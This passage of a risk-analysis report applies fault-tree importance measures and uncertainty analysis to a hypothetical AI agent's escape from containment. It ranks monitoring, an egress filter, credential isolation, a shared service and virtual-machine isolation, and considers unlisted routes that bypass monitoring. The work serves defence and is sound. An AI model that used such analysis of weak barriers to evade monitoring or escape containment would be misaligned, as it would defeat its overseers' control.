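The probability of an attempt (A) and the failure probability of monitoring (M) each multiply the probabilities of all three cut sets, so changing either one cannot reorder the four barriers other than monitoring. M does affect monitoring's own RAW, which is 1 / M. With the other illustrative inputs unchanged, monitoring would rank above the egress filter by RAW if it failed in fewer than 3% of attempts.

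The egress filter's failure probability (E) affects the ranking much more. The next table shows the effect of varying it from a tenth to ten times its illustrative value.

| E | Filter FV | Credential isolation FV | Shared service FV | Virtual-machine isolation FV | Filter RAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 46.1 |
| 0.01 (illustrative) | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 32.8 |
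| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 24.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 8.4 |

The filter rises from last to second of the five barriers by FV, behind monitoring, whose FV is always 1. It stays first by RAW throughout.

A little algebra gives the points where the filter changes places. A and M can be left out. Let R be the probability that the indirect route is open, which is 0.3 × 0.069, or 0.0207. A perfect filter prevents the escapes in which the filter would have failed while the indirect route was closed, so its benefit is E × (1 − R). Perfect credential isolation prevents those in which the indirect route would have been open while the filter held, so its benefit is R × (1 − E). Both expressions subtract the same E × R, so they are equal when

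E = R = 0.0207

A perfect shared service would still leave the indirect route open to an agent that broke out of its virtual machine, so it would remove only 0.3 × (0.069 − 0.02), or 0.0147, from R. Setting E × (1 − 0.0207) equal to 0.0147 × (1 − E) gives a crossing point of 0.0148. The same calculation for virtual-machine isolation gives 0.0058. The filter ranks last if E is below 0.0058, fourth up to 0.0148, third up to 0.0207, and second above that. The illustrative value of 0.01 is about half the highest crossing point, and few developers could estimate a filter's failure probability to within a factor of two.

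The tree's structure fixes other parts of the order. Perfect credential isolation would prevent every escape that a perfect shared service or perfect virtual-machine isolation would prevent, so neither can rank above it by FV, whatever the inputs. The shared service ranks above virtual-machine isolation whenever S exceeds V. The tree allows only eight of the 24 possible orders of the four barriers.

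The ranking by RAW is less sensitive than the ranking by FV to a poor estimate of a barrier's own failure probability. RAW is Q(1) / Q, and the estimate affects only the denominator, Q, which is the same for every barrier. In FV, the estimate multiplies the score directly.

### The probability that two barriers swap places

A crossing point shows what would reverse a ranking, but not how likely that is. To estimate that likelihood, the analyst needs a probability distribution for each uncertain input. Risk analysts often choose the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the input follows a normal curve. It suits inputs whose estimates could be several times too high or too low. Analysts usually express its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. If E has a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 10, there is a 5% chance that it exceeds 0.1 and a 5% chance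 that it is below 0.001.

The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its middle, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

The next table applies this to the three inputs that determine whether the filter outranks credential isolation. The error factors, like the medians, are illustrative.

| Input | Median | Error factor | σ | σ² |
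|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.01 | 10 | 1.400 | 1.959 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.421 | 0.178 |
| S or V (combined) | 0.069 | 5 | 0.978 | 0.957 |

The filter ranks higher when E exceeds C × (S or V). Taking logarithms turns this into a sum, so the condition becomes

D = ln E − ln C − ln(S or V) > 0

If the three inputs are independent, D is normal. Its mean is ln(0.01 / 0.0207), or −0.728. Its variance is the sum of the three values of σ², which is 3.094, so its standard deviation is 1.759. Zero is therefore 0.728 / 1.759, or 0.414, standard deviations above the mean. D exceeds zero with probability 0.34, so the two barriers would swap places about one time in three.

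The uncertainty in E contributes 63% of the variance of D. But if tests cut E's error factor from 10 to 2 and left its median at 0.01, the probability of a swap would fall only to 0.26, because the developer would still know little about the shared service and the virtual machine.

Assuming independence made the bowtie study's interval too narrow, but here it probably overstates the probability of a swap, because an analyst who has underestimated the agent's skill has probably underestimated several failure probabilities together. The probability of a swap falls to 0.29 if the logarithms of E and the combined event have a correlation of 0.5, and to 0.11 if they are perfectly correlated.

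### A probability for every rank

Most trees have no such simple condition, so analysts use Monte Carlo sampling, as the bowtie study did for its total, and also rank the barriers after each draw. One draw might give 0.004 for E, 0.35 for C and 0.05 for the combined event. R is then 0.0175, and credential isolation stays ahead of the filter. Another draw might give 0.03, 0.25 and 0.04, so that R is 0.01 and the filter moves ahead. After thousands of draws, the share in which a barrier held a given rank is its probability of holding that rank.

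The worked tree is simple enough to calculate these shares from the normal curve. The next table does so for FV, assuming that the shared service keeps the same share of the combined event. Monitoring is first in every draw. (Because of rounding, some totals are 99%.)

| Barrier | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential isolation | 66% | 34% | – | – |
| Shared service | – | 59% | 41% | – |
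| Egress filter | 34% | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| Virtual-machine isolation | – | – | 37% | 63% |

The filter ranks fourth with the illustrative inputs, but second and last are each more likely than fourth when the inputs vary. By RAW, with M held at 0.2, the filter stays first in about 96% of draws. If S and V varied independently, each with an error factor of 5, the shared service and virtual-machine isolation would also swap places in about 25% of draws.

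An analyst could treat two barriers as tied if each outranks the other in at least 30% of draws. Under this rule, the filter ties with credential isolation, the shared service and virtual-machine isolation. Those three do not tie with one another because their order is the same in every draw, so only the filter's place in the ranking is uncertain.

*Component ranking by Birnbaum importance in presence of epistemic uncertainty* warns that ignoring uncertainty can produce a wrong ranking, possibly one that errs on the unsafe side. A developer who trusted a ranking that put the filter fourth might leave a bad filter untested.

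### Rank probabilities in a reactor model

In *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization*, Borgonovo (2008) applied Monte Carlo sampling to a model of a large loss of coolant at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The model has 44 basic events and 289 minimal cut sets. Each event had an error factor of 10, and Borgonovo ran 4,096 samples.

The ranking by RAW changed little at the top and bottom. Eleven events tied for first when each input had a single value, and they stayed first in every sample. In the middle of the list, some events had a 30% chance of overtaking higher-ranked ones. In the ranking by FV, no event kept its rank in every sample. The top-ranked event had a 28% to 46% chance of falling behind each of six others.

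Borgonovo also sorted the events into categories of significance, using thresholds of 10 for RAW and 0.05 for FV. Only four events stayed in the same category in every sample. For eight events, the most likely category differed from the one based on single values, and it was always less significant. One event had an FV of 0.062 with single values, but its FV was below the threshold in 73% of samples.

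The skew of the lognormal distribution probably explains much of this. Borgonovo specified each distribution by its mean, and with an error factor of 10 the mean is 2.7 times the median. About three-quarters of draws then fall below the mean, so an event that narrowly exceeds a threshold at its mean will usually fall below it.

The worked tree's base values are medians, so its total understates the average escape probability. Averaging over the three distributions above, with A and M fixed, gives a probability of about 0.0006, or six escapes in 10,000 runs, whereas a developer who used only medians would expect three.

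According to an NRC guide that Borgonovo quotes, operators should be satisfied that uncertain data do not affect the categories they assign. Few events in this model would meet that standard if it required the same category in every sample. It is more practical to report the probability of each category and let decision-makers judge whether it is high enough.

### What to learn and what to fix

Haugen and Rausand suggest that an event's importance should depend on its place in the tree, its probability and perhaps how uncertain that probability is. FV covers only the first two. Uncertainty importance measures cover the third and help a developer choose what to investigate.

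*A Robust Measure of Uncertainty Importance* (Iman and Hora, 1990) discusses three such measures. The first is the expected fall in the variance of the top-event frequency if the analyst learned one input exactly. The second is the same quantity for the logarithm of the frequency, and the third uses shifts in the quantiles of the frequency's distribution. Dividing the first measure by the total variance expresses it as a share, called the first-order Sobol' index.

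For the worked tree, with A and M fixed and no probability allowed above 1, E accounts for 58% of the variance in the escape probability, the combined event for 32%, C for 4%, and interactions for the remaining 6%. Credential isolation ranks second by FV but contributes little uncertainty, because its error factor is only 2. A developer with these inputs might reasonably repair credential isolation and test the filter.

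An input may not be worth studying even if it contributes a large share of the uncertainty. If A had an error factor of 10 and M an error factor of 2, A would account for about two-thirds of the variance in the logarithm of the escape probability. Better data on attempts would then narrow the risk estimate the most, but would not help rank the barriers.

Aven and Nøkland (2010), in *On the use of uncertainty importance measures in reliability and risk analysis*, ask what these measures add to traditional ones such as Birnbaum importance. They propose combining a traditional measure with a related uncertainty measure. They also distinguish observable quantities, such as the number of failures, from parameters that analysts construct to describe chance.

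The distinction matters because a developer cares about actual escapes. Over 100 runs, most of the variance in the number of escapes comes from chance, and knowing the three inputs exactly would remove only about 8% of it. Over 10,000 runs, that knowledge would remove about 90%. Research into failure probabilities therefore does more to help a developer predict the number of escapes when it runs many agents than when it runs few.

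Variance shares are harder to interpret when highly uncertain inputs are multiplied together. *A new uncertainty importance measure* (Borgonovo, 2007) tested a fault tree with seven uncertain inputs. With error factors of 2, the effects of single inputs explained 94% of the variance. With error factors of 6, they explained 57%, and interactions explained the rest. In the worked tree, they would explain about 45% if A and M were uncertain as well.

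The same paper proposes a measure that does not rely on variance. It is half the average area between the result's distribution curves before and after the analyst learns an input's value. An input with no effect scores 0, and all the inputs together score 1. On the seven-input tree, this measure and a variance-based one that includes interactions ranked the same four inputs lowest but different inputs highest.

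### Bounds without distributions

A developer may have no good reason to prefer one distribution over another. In *An imprecision importance measure for uncertainty representations*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2012) note that the usual uncertainty measures start from subjective probabilities and do not reflect how imprecise those probabilities are. One alternative is to give each input only a lowest and a highest plausible value.

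Fault trees make such bounds easy to calculate. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) explains that the failure of a basic event never makes the top event less likely. The analyst can therefore calculate the tree once with every input at its lowest value and once with every input at its highest. With A and M fixed and the 5th and 95th percentiles above as limits for the other inputs, the worked tree gives escape probabilities from 0.00003 to 0.0029, or from one escape in about 33,000 runs to one in about 350.

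Dang and colleagues extend this to fuzzy numbers, which give each possible value a degree of plausibility between 0 and 1. The analyst picks a plausibility level, finds the range of values at or above that level for each input, and calculates the two bounds. Repeating this at several levels shows how the range narrows towards the most plausible result. They prove that, under mild conditions on the fuzzy numbers, any algorithm for calculating a fault tree's probability can be extended this way. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) gives a broader comparison of ways to represent uncertainty.

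Importance scores are harder to bound than the total. The filter's FV rises with E but falls as C or the probability of the combined event rises, so it reaches its extremes when some inputs are high and others are low. With the limits above, the filter's FV ranges from 0.004 to 0.98 and credential isolation's from 0.02 to 0.995. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so they don't determine which barrier ranks higher.

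Overlapping ranges do not always mean that the order is uncertain. The ranges for credential isolation and the shared service overlap too, but credential isolation ranks higher for every set of inputs. An analyst should therefore compare two barriers under the same inputs rather than by their separate ranges.

### What better information is worth

The value of information measures how much a decision would improve if the decision-maker learned something first. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) uses it to rank uncertain inputs. For each possible value of an input, the analyst finds the best decision and calculates how much better it is than the decision made without knowing that value. The average gain is the input's information value. This is an upper limit on the worth of any real test of the input, since a test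 rarely reveals the exact value.

One of their examples concerns three possible Swiss sites for storing nuclear waste. At every site, faster uplift of the rock makes erosion much more likely to expose the waste within a million years. But the same site has the lowest probability of exposure whatever the uplift rate, so learning the rate has no value for choosing among the sites. A and M have the same role as the uplift rate in the worked tree when a developer is choosing among the other four barriers.

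Information values also depend on how close the decision is. In a study of a flood basin on the Danube, Straub and colleagues found that knowing the size of indirect damage was worth up to €215,000. When they lowered the discount rate from 2% to 1%, the basin became so clearly worthwhile that this value fell to almost zero. The Sobol' indices did not change, because they measure influence on the result rather than on the decision.

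A similar calculation works for containment. Suppose a developer can halve the failure probability of either credential isolation or the filter, at the same cost. Averaged over the distributions above, improving credential isolation prevents about 1.8 escapes per 10,000 runs, and improving the filter prevents about 1.3. Without more information, the developer should choose credential isolation. The next table shows the value of learning each input before choosing.

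| Input learned first | Share of variance | Chance of changing the choice | Extra escapes prevented per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 58% | 18% | 0.57 |
| S or V (combined) | 32% | 56% | 0.37 |
| C | 4% | 30% | 0.08 |

Learning E is worth the most even though it is the least likely to change the choice. It changes the choice only when the filter is much worse than expected, and switching to the filter then prevents many more escapes. Learning about the combined event changes the choice more often, but usually between two options of similar benefit. Straub and colleagues also discuss the probability of a changed decision as a sensitivity measure, but a developer who ranked inputs by it here would investigate the wrong one first.

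*Decision-theoretic reliability sensitivity* (2021) applies the value of information to reliability models, including those with dependent inputs. The method would suit containment, because one highly skilled agent could make several estimates wrong at once. The main obstacle is that the developer must specify the options and their costs before calculating anything.

### Routes missing from the tree

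Distributions and bounds cover only the inputs in the fault tree. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) notes that fault trees have difficulty representing epistemic uncertainty explicitly, and also ontological uncertainty, which concerns what the model leaves out. An analyst can at least add a placeholder event for an unlisted route and see how much it would matter.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unlisted route is open with probability 0.02. The escape probability then rises from 0.000305 to 0.0005 (one escape in about 2,000 runs) if monitoring covers the route, and to 0.0013 (one in 770) if it does not.

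| Event | FV, original tree | FV, monitored extra route | FV, unmonitored extra route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Credential isolation | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Shared service | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Egress filter | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Virtual-machine isolation | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Unlisted route | – | 0.39 | 0.77 |

The five barriers keep their order in both cases, but most improvements would achieve much less than they do in the original tree. With the monitored route, perfect credential isolation would prevent 40% of escapes instead of 67%. Monitoring keeps its full value only if it covers the new route, which favors monitoring that does not depend on knowing the routes in advance.

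Omitting a route from the tree can also change the ranking if that route relies on a listed barrier. In the tree for the OpenAI incident, including the package service's own internet connection moved credential isolation from second place to joint last. No distribution for C or S would have revealed that this route was missing.

An analyst can't estimate the probability of a route that nobody has thought of, but can calculate how high it would have to be to affect a decision. In the worked tree, an extra monitored route with a probability of 0.03 would halve the FV of every barrier except monitoring. If testers keep finding unexpected ways out of similar environments, a developer should spend some of the budget looking for more.

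### Tiers with reversal conditions

Exact ranks change easily, so a developer can report tiers instead and state what would change them. The next table does this for the worked tree, using FV to rank the barriers for improvement. The filter has no tier because it could plausibly rank anywhere from second place to last.

| Tier | Barrier | Reversal condition |
|---|---|---|
| First | Monitoring | Loses its guaranteed first place if some route bypasses it |
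| Second | Credential isolation | Falls behind the filter if E exceeds 0.0207 |
| Second | Shared service | Falls behind the filter if E exceeds 0.0148, and behind virtual-machine isolation if S is less than V |
| Third | Virtual-machine isolation | Falls behind the filter if E exceeds 0.0058 |
| Not yet placed | Egress filter | Needs a better estimate of E |

Each numerical limit holds only while the other inputs keep their illustrative values, so it is better to give the general condition as well. The filter overtakes credential isolation when E exceeds C × (S or V). If an audit lowered the estimate of C from 0.3 to 0.2, the limit for E would fall from 0.0207 to 0.0138.

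In the list of barriers to protect, which uses RAW, the filter stays first unless the probability that monitoring fails is lower than the probability that at least one route is open. With the illustrative inputs, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.03, so E would have to exceed 0.18 for monitoring to rank first.

A barrier may lie close to the boundary between two tiers. In Borgonovo's reactor model, one event had a 51% chance of belonging to the highest category and a 49% chance of belonging to the one below. Reporting both figures would show readers how uncertain the event's category was.

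The conditions under which a ranking reverses are harder to find by hand in larger trees. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a formal language for statements about fault trees, with an algorithm that finds the input values for which a statement is true. For example, an analyst could find when the filter would have failed in more than half of all escapes, which in the worked tree is when E exceeds 0.0203. The language compares probabilities with fixed thresholds, so it would need an extension to compare two barriers' importance scores directly.
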